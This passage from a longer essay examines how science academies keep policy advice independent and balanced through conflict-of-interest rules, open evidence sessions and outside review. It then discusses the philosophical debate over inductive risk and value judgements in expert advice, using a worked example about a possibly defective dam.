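A toxicologist with $20,000 of shares in a pesticide's manufacturer, for example, could not normally serve on a study of that pesticide. One who left the manufacturer's board three years ago, or who had written an article calling for a ban, could serve if the academies disclosed this. The policy is sensible up to a point, since people who have spent years on a subject have usually said something about it. But it depends on candidates reporting fully, and POGO argues that it still admits people with problematic interests.

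The academies also publish the names and short biographies of proposed members, usually before the appointments are final, so that the public can object. The Animal Welfare Institute's *National Academies' Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* objects to a provisional committee on whether government-funded research needs monkeys and other primates. Ten of the 13 members had used animals in research, and only three had any expertise in alternatives. The complaint is reasonable, because a scientist whose career depends on primate experiments has a stake in the answer even without owning any shares. But these scientists also know best what the experiments can do, so a committee without them would be poorly equipped to answer the question.

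Frederick Anderson, a lawyer with 30 years' experience on the academies' committees and panels, complained in Issues in Science and Technology in 2003 that balanced panels had come to resemble public hearings before neutral judges. Scientists whom the academies consider too conflicted or biased to serve can still speak at an open meeting but take no part in writing the report. Anderson believed that paperwork, publicity and the embarrassment of a public rejection also discouraged good scientists from volunteering.

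He still wanted to exclude people with acute, direct financial conflicts and those who intensely advocate a position. Otherwise, he wanted the academies to choose the best experts, balance disciplines instead of interest groups, and let members question one another in confidence about their ties and biases. IAP, the academies' global network, similarly says that the most competent people in a field often hold posts that look like conflicts of interest, and has concluded that no rigid set of rules will work.

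Anderson admits that his evidence is impressionistic and that nobody has collected data. His complaint is most convincing for small fields such as missile defence, where a strict rule could exclude nearly everyone who understands the subject. In a large field, an academy can usually find experts without a direct stake and hear those with one as witnesses. Under his remedy, members can correct a colleague's bias only if some of them know as much as the colleague and do not share the bias.

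### Open evidence and closed deliberation

Once the committee starts work, lobbyists may try to influence it privately. The academies therefore open most evidence-gathering meetings to the public, and they keep a file of documents from outsiders that anyone can inspect. The committee then deliberates in private, so that sponsors and campaigners cannot pressure members who change their minds.

This mixture came out of a legal dispute. Marchsteiner's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* explains that a 1972 law requires many of the committees that advise federal agencies to meet standards for transparency, balance and open meetings. In the 1990s animal rights activists won a court case against the academy, and Benowitz's *Suit Puts Focus On Advisory Panel Consensus-Building* reported that a lawsuit might force it to open its committees' proceedings to the public. In December 1997, the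 U.S. Congress' *Federal Advisory Committee Act* amendments exempted the academy's committees from the general law and gave them separate duties.

Those duties now stand in the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*. A federal agency may use advice from a committee that worked under an agreement with it only if these conditions hold:

- No agency or federal officer actually managed or controlled the committee.
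- The academy published the members' names and gave the public a reasonable opportunity to comment on them.
- It made its best efforts to avoid conflicts of interest, to balance the committee fairly and to ensure that the report reflects its own independent judgement. If a conflict was unavoidable, it disclosed the conflict promptly.
- It opened the evidence sessions to the public and published a short summary of each closed meeting, including who attended and what they discussed.
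- It published the report and the names of the main outside reviewers.

Exceptions apply to matters that the freedom of information law protects, such as military secrets. The academy can then publish a shortened report, which seriously limits outside checks on reports about subjects like nuclear weapons.

The law lets the academy decide what counts as a fair balance, and requires it to name any reviewers but not to have a report reviewed. The penalty is unusual because it falls on the agency, which is barred from using the advice. Anyone who dislikes a report therefore has a reason to look for faults in the procedure as well as in the science. Such complaints can have an effect. *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) reported that the academies were having their procedures reviewed in one contested case.

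Anderson wanted fewer public sessions and more confidential ones. He argued that in private, scientists can drop positions they have taken in public, and interest groups have no audience to perform for. He also described a panel of the Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board reviewing the dangers of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. One member reported such intense lobbying by environmental groups, industry and the agency's own staff that the panel's meetings seemed to be for show. If that account is accurate, lobbying continued outside the open meetings.

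The drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot find out who argued for what, or why a finding became weaker between drafts. For most reports, the American rules still provide the transparency that Gottstein and Matz wanted, because outsiders can compare the evidence with the conclusions even though they never hear the argument that connected them.

### Outside review and the sponsor

After months together, committee members may stop noticing weaknesses that would be obvious to a stranger. Once all the members are satisfied with a draft, the academies send it to outside experts, whose names are withheld from the committee during the review. The reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions, not whether they personally agree. They also check that the tone is impartial and that the committee has considered other viewpoints.

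The committee must respond to reviewers' comments but does not have to accept them. One or two outside experts decide whether the response is adequate. This prevents the committee from dismissing its critics and a single hostile reviewer from blocking the report.

The academies do not show the report or its findings to the sponsor until the review is over, and then they allow only minor editorial corrections. A ministry that sponsors a report therefore has no opportunity to ask for softer wording. This rule probably protects independence more than any other.

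The academies reserve the right to change a report in preparation because of an "external landscape" or other emerging issue, and they may give titles, summaries and legal questions an additional internal review. There are good reasons for this, but the drafts and review documents stay confidential even after publication, so if a summary becomes milder, readers cannot tell whether a reviewer found an error or somebody was worried about the reaction in Washington.

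Errors can also enter a report after it has been reviewed. In November 2026 the academies delayed a report on how journals correct the scientific record because some of its references gave the wrong first names for authors. The National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) explains that staff had added references in response to the reviewers' comments and that nobody had done a final check. The errors did not affect the findings, and the academies published the report five days late.

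These procedures take time, and participants in the INGSA workshop noted that academy studies generally take several months or longer, which makes them better suited to chronic problems than to urgent decisions. For urgent, narrow questions, the National Academies offer "rapid expert consultations", which contain no consensus findings, conclusions or recommendations. The name describes them accurately, but a minister in a hurry may still present the result as the academy's view. A standing committee, such as CISAC, can reduce the delay by studying a subject before an emergency arises.

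### The European division of labour

In the United States, the same committee usually reviews the evidence and makes the recommendations. A reader who dislikes the recommendations may suspect that the committee selected its evidence to fit them. The European Commission guards against this by leaving the evidence review to SAPEA and the recommendations to the Chief Scientific Advisors. A government could accept SAPEA's account of solar radiation modification, for instance, and still reject the Advisors' call for a moratorium.

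The Royal Irish Academy described how the system worked in 2020. The advisers could act on a request or on their own initiative, and they reported to all the European Commissioners collectively. A typical project took a year, and the system could not produce short-term responses. A unit inside the Commission surveyed the policy background. The advisers' chair, the physicist Rolf-Dieter Heuer, recommended that scientists and policymakers define the question together, over several rounds if necessary.

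The separation is useful but incomplete, because SAPEA's solar radiation group still had to decide which policy options to list, and the two bodies can influence each other while they work in parallel. The Commission also helps shape the question, as it did through its scoping paper on solar radiation modification. However, SAPEA was more open with its drafts than the National Academies, since outside experts could criticise them at a workshop.

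### Options and dissent in the Vienna Theses

The German academy Leopoldina and the Austrian Academy of Sciences published nine "Vienna Theses" on scientific advice in February 2023. The Austrian academy's president, Heinz Faßmann, said that during the Covid-19 pandemic scientists had sometimes acted like politicians, while politicians had hidden behind science. According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Policy advice* (2023), scientists should usually offer several options instead of recommending one, and only politicians should make the decision.

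This is close to Gottstein's rule and stricter than American practice. Under the National Academies' guidelines, a committee may explain why it prefers a particular option, and it should make specific recommendations that named actors have the power to carry out. The Academies' procedure therefore protects independence and balance much better than it protects neutrality between political goals. A committee can follow every rule and still recommend one party's policy, and that advice is not neutral in Gottstein's sense unless the statement of task specifies the goal.

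Leaving out recommendations does not guarantee neutrality either. One suggestion from the INGSA workshop was that academies could write reports that make no explicit recommendations but still "imply best options". Pielke would have good reason to call that stealth advocacy. Readers can dispute an open recommendation more easily than a list that gives one option ten careful pages and the others a paragraph each.

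In *Policy advice yes*, written for the German parliament's office of technology assessment, Grunwald (2023) welcomes the focus on options and the thesis that scientists should question how a problem is framed and propose alternatives, as an academy would do with the dam. But he objects to the claim that academies know who really has expertise, because some expertise lies outside academies and even outside science. He adds that the theses leave out academy members' own interests, such as protecting biotechnology research from ethical restrictions. The theses are also only principles for discussion, and they include nothing like the American rules on conflicts of interest and review, which would help an academy follow them.

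The theses and the US academies also differ on how to handle disagreement. Anderson says that the National Academies strongly prefer reports without dissents and work hard to reconcile members' views. He supports this because he thinks a separate statement weakens the report and gives interest groups a last chance to perform. The Vienna Theses also aim for a broad consensus, but not as an end in itself, and they call for any well-founded dissent to be presented openly.

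Consensus has advantages for a government. If members with different starting points agree on a finding, it is less likely to reflect one person's politics, and a minister cannot choose the expert he likes best. But a text that everyone can sign may be vague or leave out the worst case. When a mistake could be catastrophic, a government needs to know whether two competent members of a committee of 12 think the danger is much greater than the others do.

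The best solution is probably to record the disagreement without naming who held each view. The committee can write that its members disagreed about how likely the dam was to fail, explain which evidence each side relied on, and describe what further inspection would settle the question. The American review guidelines already require committees to acknowledge uncertainty and consider other viewpoints, so requiring this would be a small change.

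### Checks for a finished report

Most of these checks need only the report and its list of members, and none requires special knowledge of the science.

- Read the statement of task before the conclusions. Find out who paid, and look for words such as "safe" or "acceptable" that conceal a judgement.
- List the options that an opponent of the sponsor would want to see, including doing nothing. If one is missing, the report should explain why.
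- Look at the members' disclosures and see whether one employer, discipline or side of the dispute dominates. Check the reviewers for at least one likely critic.
- Trace each main recommendation back to its evidence. If it depends on a view about acceptable risk or cost, the authors should say so and say whose view it is.
- Compare the summary with the chapters, since doubts sometimes disappear on the way.
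- Look for disagreement. If experts outside the committee are divided and the report mentions no division, the authors should explain how they settled it.
- Look up a few of the references behind the most important conclusion, and make sure they exist and support it.

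## The objection that scientific findings already contain value judgements

A report can pass all these checks and still depend on moral judgements that its authors made while deciding what the evidence showed. Even an academy that lists options without recommending any faces this problem, because it still has to say how risky each option is. Philosophers call the problem inductive risk, meaning the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim when the evidence is incomplete.

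Critics use this objection to attack the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging whether the evidence supports a scientific claim. Defenders of the ideal accept that values help decide which questions scientists study, which experiments are too cruel to perform and how governments use the results. They also allow preferences that serve knowledge itself, such as a preference for precise and coherent theories.

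In *Inductive risk*, Dressel (2022) discusses two reasons for wanting the ideal. The first is that people rely on science when they make plans, so scientists whose values shaped their findings would narrow other people's choices without their consent. The second is the danger of wishful thinking, since wanting a dam to be sound is no evidence that it is.

### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, looked for an argument that would apply even to a perfect scientist. He thought it too weak to point out that scientists have prejudices, or that somebody has to decide which problems are worth studying. A defender of the ideal can answer that good scientists try to overcome their prejudices, and that people choose problems before the research begins. Rudner's own argument concerns the research itself:

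1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.

Conclusion: scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

When testing samples, we would want to be much surer that a drug contains no poisonous ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill people. Rudner sees the same judgement in ordinary statistics. A researcher who tests at the 5 per cent level accepts that, when there is no real effect, about one test in twenty will seem to show one. Rudner quotes a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about this level or the other usual levels. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project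 scientists were, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they considered that sure enough.

Rudner argued that accepting a hypothesis involves weighing such consequences, whether or not scientists do so consciously. He thought they would be more objective if they recognised this, because a scientist who makes these judgements by intuition leaves part of the scientific method uncontrolled.

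### The dam again

Much can depend on the judgement, as when the ministry asks, "Is this dam safe?" Suppose the engineers put the probability of a dangerous defect at 0.10. If the minister empties the reservoir and the dam is sound, farmers lose their water for nothing, a loss of 1 unit. If he leaves it full and the dam is defective, the loss is 20 units more than if he had emptied it. The two correct choices count as zero because only the extra loss from a wrong choice matters.

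The expected cost of each action is the cost of the mistake multiplied by its probability:

- Emptying the reservoir: 0.90 × 1 = 0.90
- Leaving it full: 0.10 × 20 = 2.00

Emptying is cheaper on average, so the minister should do it. To get a general rule, let p be the probability of a defect, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed defect. Emptying is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × F.

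Collecting the terms with p on one side gives p × (F + M) > F, and therefore

p > F / (F + M).

The minister should act if the probability of failure exceeds the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a missed failure. Here that threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048. The engineers' estimate of 0.10 is higher, so the dam counts as unsafe.

Suppose that only a few fields lie below the dam, so that a missed defect would cost 4 units instead of 20. The threshold rises to 1/5, or 0.20, and the estimate of 0.10 now falls below it. Leaving the reservoir full has an expected cost of 0.40, against 0.90 for emptying it, so the dam counts as safe even though the concrete and the measurements are the same. An engineer who answers "safe" or "unsafe" has therefore used somebody's view of what the valley is worth, perhaps without realising it.

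The rule also contains a value judgement, because it requires the minister to minimise average cost. Someone who thinks a catastrophe deserves extra weight would empty the reservoir at a lower probability.

### Judgements made before the conclusion

The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists also face this problem at earlier stages of their work, so an academy could not avoid it by refusing to call anything safe. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) takes its examples from experiments in which researchers gave rats dioxin to see whether it causes cancer.

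Some rats develop cancer without any dioxin, so the researchers must decide how much more cancer the dosed animals need to have before they attribute the difference to dioxin. A strict standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects, and a lax standard does the opposite. The researchers can reduce both kinds of error at once only by improving the experiment, for instance by using more animals. A false alarm could lead to costly and pointless regulation, while a missed effect could leave the public exposed to a poison.

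Researchers also have to decide whether an ambiguous slide of a rat's liver shows a tumour. They then need a model to estimate the effect of small doses. One model assumes that there is a harmless dose, and another that the risk falls in a straight line towards zero as the dose falls. The minister sees only the result, so he cannot weigh the risks the researchers took in reaching it.

Douglas gives values only an indirect role at these stages, which is to help decide how much evidence is enough. She agrees with the philosopher Carl Hempel, who introduced the term inductive risk, that a value judgement can neither support a hypothesis nor count against it. A scientist who dislikes the chemical industry, for example, may not treat that dislike as evidence that dioxin causes cancer. This distinction is a good answer to the worry about wishful thinking, although an outsider may find it hard to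 check whether a scientist has kept to it.

Scientists sometimes weigh these consequences openly. Douglas told MSUToday, Michigan State University's news site, that in papers on dioxin she was "continually seeing" scientists justify their choices with concerns about too much or too little regulation. This supports her claim that values enter such research, but not her further claim that they must.

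*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) separates critics' claim that scientists cannot avoid value judgements from their claim that scientists should not try to. The first claim is weaker than it looks. A pathologist could roll a die to classify each doubtful slide, and it is hard to say which moral view that would express. But it would be irresponsible to roll a die to decide whether a substance is poisonous. Douglas holds that scientists, whose statements carry authority, share everyone's duty to consider the foreseeable results of a mistake.

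Dressel similarly concludes that a perfect reasoner should sometimes use moral values, but is not forced to use them in a way that refutes the ideal. The argument applies when the evidence leaves a choice open, the scientist cannot avoid choosing, and the consequences outside science are serious. Advice on high-risk decisions nearly always meets the conditions about evidence and consequences, so the ideal's defenders mostly try to show that scientists can avoid choosing.

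### Fixed scales

Governments often want findings in a standard form, such as a level of confidence. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), the philosopher Katie Steele argues that this raises Rudner's problem again, even if scientists never flatly accept or reject a hypothesis. In her view, advisers who must choose between reporting "medium" and "high" confidence need to guess which policy each label would lead to and judge how good or bad the results would be.

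Suppose the ministry's form for the dam has three boxes for risk: "low" (below 0.05), "medium" (0.05 to 0.20) and "high" (above 0.20). An engineer with a firm estimate of 0.10 can tick "medium" without making a value judgement. But an engineer who can say only that the probability lies between 0.03 and 0.15 could tick "low" or "medium", and knows that ticking "medium" will probably lead to the reservoir being emptied. Steele's argument is strongest in cases like this second one, where the adviser's knowledge does not fit the form's categories.

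In *Science advice*, Blessenohl and Sarikaya (2022) reply that advisers should choose the wording that will give policymakers the most accurate beliefs. How a minister will understand "medium" is a question about the minister's psychology, not about morals. This rule is useful when scientists know what they want to convey, but it gives less guidance to the engineer, who has a range rather than a single probability. Blessenohl and Sarikaya also admit that their rule seems to require lying whenever a lie would leave the minister better informed. A simpler solution is to change the form so that the engineer can tick two boxes or write down the range.

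### Jeffrey: report the probability

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied to Rudner that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. He argued that they should instead report how probable each one is and leave it to others to act.

His main example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus, which a doctor wants to give to a child and a vet wants to give to a pet monkey. The statement "this vaccine is free from live virus" does not specify who will receive it, so the scientist cannot judge from it how bad a mistake would be. A standard strict enough for the child would stop the vet from using vaccine that is good enough for the monkey. If the scientist instead gives the doctor and the vet the probability that the vaccine is free from live virus, each can weigh it against how bad a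 mistake would be for their own patient.

The dam's engineers can likewise report a probability of 0.10 and leave the minister to judge how bad each error would be. They can also work out his options in advance by using the rule in reverse. At a probability of 0.10, emptying the reservoir and leaving it full have equal expected losses when a missed defect is 0.90/0.10, or nine, times as bad as a false alarm. So the engineers can write that anyone who thinks a missed defect is more than nine times as bad should empty the reservoir, and anyone who thinks it less bad should leave it full. This helps the minister a great deal and doesn't require the engineers to judge what the valley is worth.

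Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who settles on a probability, he said, has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability, and accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. This matters in practice because an estimate of 0.04 instead of 0.10 would reverse the decision when a missed defect costs 20. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his view and conceded that the difficulties "may be fatal". He also admitted that his account did not resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks list the laws of electrodynamics without giving their probability.

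Rudner's answer is weak as a claim about belief, because people can be fairly confident that it will rain without first deciding to accept a hypothesis about their own confidence. His answer works much better for published reports. If a committee's members hesitate between probabilities of 0.03 and 0.15 and the committee prints 0.10, it has decided that 0.10 is good enough for the minister to use, and a mistake could be harmful. Steele also uses the difference between private and public decisions to strengthen this part of Rudner's argument.

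Jeffrey's reply succeeds against Rudner's main argument when scientists have a well-founded probability, as they might if the dam belonged to a common type with decades of failure records. It helps little when nobody has a good basis for choosing one number. It also does not answer Douglas, because researchers who report a probability have already chosen their data and models.

### Betz: say only what is beyond reasonable doubt

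Betz proposes that scientists weaken their claims until each one is practically certain, as well established as the fact that plutonium is toxic or that coal burns. If the evidence does not support a single probability, they can report a range. If it does not support a range, they can say which outcomes are possible or admit that nobody knows. He imagines a "frank scientist" who tells politicians that the effects of a policy are unpredictable, lists consequences that are consistent with current knowledge, and leaves them to decide how cautious to be.

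His real example is guidance for scientists who write the UN climate panel's reports, which distinguishes six states of knowledge and recommends a suitable kind of statement for each. The states range from barely understanding a process to being able to give a full probability distribution for a quantity. As Betz reads it, experts who cannot agree on a numerical range should give an order of magnitude instead of publishing a doubtful one.

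He also has an answer to Douglas. The dioxin researchers can report their results under both a strict and a lax statistical standard, count the doubtful slides both ways, and use both models of the effects of small doses. They then do not have to choose between the options, provided they can identify all the choices that matter. Reporting every combination may be difficult, because the number grows quickly. Three choices with two options each give eight sets of results, and ten such choices give 1,024.

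Suppose the dam's engineers follow Betz and report a probability between 0.03 and 0.15. The table compares this range with their earlier estimate of 0.10, counting a false alarm as a loss of 1 unit.

| Cost of a missed defect | Threshold for emptying | Estimate of 0.10 | Range of 0.03 to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | Leave full | Leave full |
| 20 | 0.048 | Empty | Undecided |
| 40 | 0.024 | Empty | Empty |

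If a missed defect counts as a loss of 4, the whole range lies below the threshold, so the minister can leave the reservoir full without knowing the exact probability. By hedging, the engineers avoid a judgement they did not need to make. If a missed defect counts as a loss of 20, the threshold falls inside the range. Leaving the reservoir full then has the lower expected loss at a probability of 0.03 (0.60, against 0.97 for emptying it), but emptying it has the lower expected loss at 0.15 (0.85, against 3.00 for leaving it full).

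The minister then needs another rule. He will empty the reservoir if he compares the worst figure for each action (3.00 against 0.97), but leave it full if he compares the best (0.60 against 0.85). Jeffrey calls the cautious rule an extreme of pessimism but allows that it may be right in some conditions, which nobody had managed to describe. Betz would not regard the open result as a failure, because deciding how cautious to be is the minister's job in a democracy.

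The more serious difficulty is how the engineers chose the ends of the range. If they had put the lower end at 0.05 instead of 0.03, the whole range would lie above 0.048, and the minister would have to empty the reservoir. If they had widened it to between 0.01 and 0.30 to be safer, even the case with a loss of 4 would be undecided. Betz quotes Douglas's reply to this kind of hedging from her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*. She argues that scientists who state their uncertainty must still decide that the statement is accurate enough, and that this is a moral decision because it involves judging that a remaining error would not matter much.

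Betz answers that scientists can always weaken the claim further, until no doubt of practical importance is left. Several philosophers have objected that this would leave little useful advice. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* (Ward and Creel, 2024) collects these objections and gives a deliberately extreme example. To be as sure about the climate as we are that coal burns, scientists might have to predict that the average surface temperature will change by between −5°C and 15°C over the next century. Another objection is that scientists may be unsure even about what is possible. Somebody also has to judge which doubts are reasonable before calling a claim "beyond reasonable doubt".

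Hedging therefore refutes the claim that scientists must always give a plain answer, and it often deals with Douglas's examples too. It fails when a statement hedged enough to be nearly certain would be too vague to help. Perhaps scientists should then report a narrower range and admit that it is not beyond doubt, but this gives up Betz's guarantee that advice contains no moral judgement about error.

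Ward and Creel defend hedging for a different reason, based on the principle that a government should be able to justify its laws to everyone who has to obey them. If a scientific claim depends on standards that many citizens reject, scientists should qualify it until people can assess it by standards they share. This gives academies a good reason to hedge even if no finding is free of values. It also doesn't require complete agreement among scientists. Such a requirement would have ruled out action on smoking while tobacco companies were paying researchers to create doubt.

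### Carrier: advice tied to stated values

If scientists have a duty to consider the consequences of error, someone must decide whose values they should use. Blessenohl and Sarikaya argue that it would be undemocratic for scientists to use their own. A minister can ignore a campaign group's moral views but cannot responsibly ignore scientists on whether a pollutant is toxic, so any moral views that influenced the scientists' answer would also influence the law without the minister's agreement. Disclosing those views would not help much, because the minister could not work out what the scientists would have said without them.

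Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, proposes an adjusted value-free ideal. He concedes that advice without any values would be mostly useless, but distinguishes between promoting a value and presupposing one. Scientists may state a goal as a condition, or accept it as part of a government commission, without endorsing it. This is close to Gottstein's conditional advice, but Carrier also applies it to judgements about error. A committee might write, "If overestimating side effects is better than underestimating them, these measures follow." He wants advisers to prepare several packages of advice, each based on different goals, so that politicians on opposite sides can find one that fits their aims.

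One of his examples shows how easily a value judgement can be mistaken for a fact. In 2006 and 2007 the economists William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern disagreed about whether present spending on climate protection would be profitable. Nordhaus discounted future costs and benefits by 6 per cent a year and concluded that it would not. Stern used 1.4 per cent and concluded that it would. At 6 per cent, damage worth 1,000 units a century from now counts as about 3 units today, but at 1.4 per cent it counts as about 249. Nordhaus had based his rate on interest rates at the time, which made it look like an observation. Stern objected that the rate determined how much of the burden each generation should bear and was therefore an ethical choice. Nordhaus later let users of his model choose the rate, so they could see the results of either view.

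Carrier also gives an example of advisers leaving values out altogether. In 2001 the German Radiation Protection Commission examined the possible dangers of long-term mobile phone use. It refused to recommend lower radiation limits as a precaution, because it regarded the desirable level of protection as a political question. Carrier calls this refusal to consider social factors "politically barren". The commission was right that the choice was political, but it would have been more useful, and no less neutral, if it had set out which limits would suit different degrees of caution and let the government choose.

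His proposal is the best reply to the claim that scientists should not try to avoid value judgements. Scientists can take responsibility for the consequences of error by telling the minister where the result depends on how much each error matters. They do not have to decide for the minister how much each error matters.

The proposal works less well for small technical decisions. Carrier accepts that politicians cannot classify liver slides, and suggests that advisers state the general principle behind such choices, for example that they treat likely risks as grounds for action before anyone has proved harm. Stating the principle is useful, but two pathologists who both prefer false alarms to missed tumours may still classify a slide differently because one has a stronger preference. When the difference could change the result, the committee should report both classifications.

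### Stamenkovic: keep values to a minimum

Stamenkovic (2024), in *Straightening the 'value-laden turn'*, wants scientists to keep the influence of moral values as small as possible when they accept or reject claims, though he does not think they can or should exclude those values completely. He combines Betz's hedging with a model by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which values may raise the amount of evidence that scientists require but never lower it below their discipline's standard.

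The rule protects what Stamenkovic calls the scientific corpus, the common body of claims that scientists treat as established. Engineers use it to design bridges and aircraft, doctors use it to treat patients, and other researchers build on it. If toxicologists admitted weak claims because they feared a particular chemical, the errors could mislead people working on different problems. He also argues that scientists generally prefer missing a truth to accepting a falsehood, and that science already has a problem with results that nobody can reproduce.

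This strictness would be dangerous if governments waited for the same level of proof before acting. Stamenkovic avoids this by separating the corpus from claims that people act on. A ministry may act on much weaker evidence to avoid a possible danger, as long as nobody pretends that the danger is established. At a probability of 0.10, no engineer would enter "this dam is defective" in the corpus, but the minister should still empty the reservoir if a missed defect would mean a loss of 20. The distinction is lost when a committee writes "there is no established defect" and the minister reads it as "the dam is safe".

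The International Agency for Research on Cancer, one of his examples, keeps the two questions fairly separate. It classifies evidence from human studies on whether a substance causes cancer as sufficient, limited, inadequate or suggesting that it does not. A government can then decide whether limited evidence justifies a ban. Steele's problem can still arise at the boundaries between categories, since evidence counts as sufficient only if experts have ruled out chance and bias with "reasonable confidence". Stamenkovic replies that the agency bases such categories on scientific values, not moral ones. This is plausible for most substances, but less so when experts disagree about how much confidence is reasonable and know that a ban depends on the answer.

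He also hopes that keeping values to a minimum will protect public trust, but the evidence he cites is mixed. One set of online experiments was rather unfavourable to scientists who let values influence their work, while another found little effect overall and a benefit when scientists acknowledged that they valued public health.

Stamenkovic's model is a good answer to anyone who would let moral concern lower the standard for scientific knowledge in general. It is less complete as a guide to advice, because academies advising on dangerous decisions mostly handle claims that are not yet in the corpus. For those claims, Stamenkovic relies on Betz's hedging, so his model has the same difficulties.

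### When the danger is high and the evidence thin

The greater the possible loss, the harder it is to leave the remaining judgement to the minister. If missing a defect is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/1,001, or just under 0.001. Engineers may be able to tell a probability of 0.10 from one of 0.30, but for a single unusual dam they will rarely be able to tell 0.0005 from 0.002. A range that reflects this uncertainty will usually include the threshold, and whether it does can depend on small technical choices.

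A committee in this position has to decide which models are credible enough to include, where to end the range, and when to stop investigating. Ward and Creel note that suspending judgement carries inductive risks of its own, and here the reservoir stays full while the committee waits. The data do not fully settle these decisions, and the committee cannot simply pass them to the minister, because they require expert knowledge.

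The committee can still make these value judgements easier to examine. It can ask the ministry beforehand which error it most wants to avoid, then repeat the calculation with and without each disputed model. It can write in the final report, for instance, that the upper end of the range depends on one pessimistic model that half the members would have left out. The minister can then see that his decision depends on a model he cannot judge himself, and ask other experts about it.

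Advice of this kind is not strictly free of value judgements, though it may still be neutral between political goals. If every party wants to protect the valley and trusts the same experts, including the pessimistic model favours none of them. But if the parties disagree about how much to give up for the sake of caution, as the two governments did over the reactor near Munich, a committee that leans towards caution gives one side an advantage, even if no member intended this.

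## The objection that experts should not frame high-risk choices alone

Some critics of neutral advice worry less about how academies weigh evidence than about who decides what the problem is, which harms to estimate and which remedies to compare. A committee can tell the minister exactly how cautious it has been and still have studied the wrong danger. These critics want the people who will live with the consequences to share in framing the problem, especially when a mistake could be catastrophic.

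### Questions that science cannot answer

In the early 1970s Americans were arguing about the safety of nuclear power, and politicians looked to scientists for an answer. The physicist Alvin Weinberg thought scientists often could not give one. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), he used the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that "can be asked of science and yet which cannot be answered by science".

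US regulations allowed people living near a nuclear installation an average of up to 170 millirems of radiation a year. In experiments, a much higher dose of 30 roentgens of X-rays doubled the mutation rate in mice. If the effect falls in proportion to the dose, 150 millirems should raise the rate by half a per cent. But researchers would need about 8 billion mice to confirm such a small increase directly with 95 per cent confidence.

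The chance of a catastrophic reactor accident is just as hard to check. Engineers estimated it from the failure rates of individual parts, at around one in 10 million per reactor per year. Testing that figure would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and even then we could expect only one accident. The engineers also could not prove that they had thought of every way a reactor might fail.

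A reply in the journal Minerva, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, pointed out that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The difference matters because a minister may sensibly wait for a result due next year, but gains nothing by waiting for an experiment that would need 8 billion mice.

Weinberg thought that a scientist's main duty in such debates was to say where science ends. He complained that neither side in the dispute over low doses of radiation would admit that nobody could resolve the question. This is compatible with neutral advice, since an academy can report that nobody can measure an effect without favouring either side. But he also held that scientists have no monopoly on wisdom where science ends, and that the public should join the debate.

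He admitted that public discussion made remote accidents seem likely and that American reactors had accumulated one safety system after another, but on balance he approved of the result. Soviet engineers, who faced no such public discussion, had until recently built pressurised water reactors without the containment shells that hold in radioactivity after an accident. The comparison is some evidence that public discussion improved safety, but it is weak because the United States also had an influential expert committee on reactor safety, which may deserve much of the credit.

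### Post-normal science

In September 1993, the month of Gottstein's talk in Rome, Funtowicz and Ravetz published *Science for the Post-Normal Age*. They considered Weinberg's examples too close to ordinary applied science, because most differed from it only in scale or feasibility. Problems such as rising seas also bring people's purposes into conflict. "Post-normal" plays on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term "normal science", the routine puzzle-solving that scientists do between scientific revolutions.

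Their best-known device is a diagram with uncertainty on the horizontal axis and decision stakes on the vertical. Uncertainty runs from inexact measurements, which standard statistics can handle, through doubts about whether a method is reliable, to the border of ignorance. The stakes include all the costs, benefits and value commitments of the people involved. Curved bands around the origin divide the diagram into three zones, which the table describes with examples based on the dam.

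| Zone | Uncertainty and stakes | Example | Who judges the quality of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied science | Both low | Testing the concrete by a standard method | Specialists and those who use the results |
| Professional consultancy | At least one moderate, neither high | An engineer's opinion on an unusual dam, written for its owner | The client as well |
| Post-normal science | At least one high | Whether to remove a dam that farmers need and people downstream fear | Everyone with a stake |

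In the outer zone, Funtowicz and Ravetz want an "extended peer community", in which everyone with a stake helps check the evidence, as fellow specialists do in ordinary science. Traditional methods are still used, but a wider group sets the problems and evaluates the solutions.

People who raise this objection give two reasons. One is that affected people know things that experts miss. Local residents were the first to notice a pattern in the vague symptoms of what doctors now call Lyme disease. An official measurement of a pollutant may be an average that hides short, damaging peaks, and somebody who lives beside the factory is well placed to notice them. The other reason is that high-risk decisions need the consent of the people they affect. Coastal cities may have to start rebuilding or moving people long before anyone can forecast the sea level accurately, and residents will not accept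 such sacrifices merely because experts tell them to.

The argument from knowledge shows that affected people make valuable witnesses and critics, but not that they can judge a statistical model. Specialists still had to find out that ticks carried Lyme disease. The argument from consent supports giving people a say in the decision, but Gottstein could reply that they already have one through the politicians they elect. Both arguments are more convincing when applied to framing, because residents can often tell that an inquiry has left out what worries them even if they can't follow its calculations.

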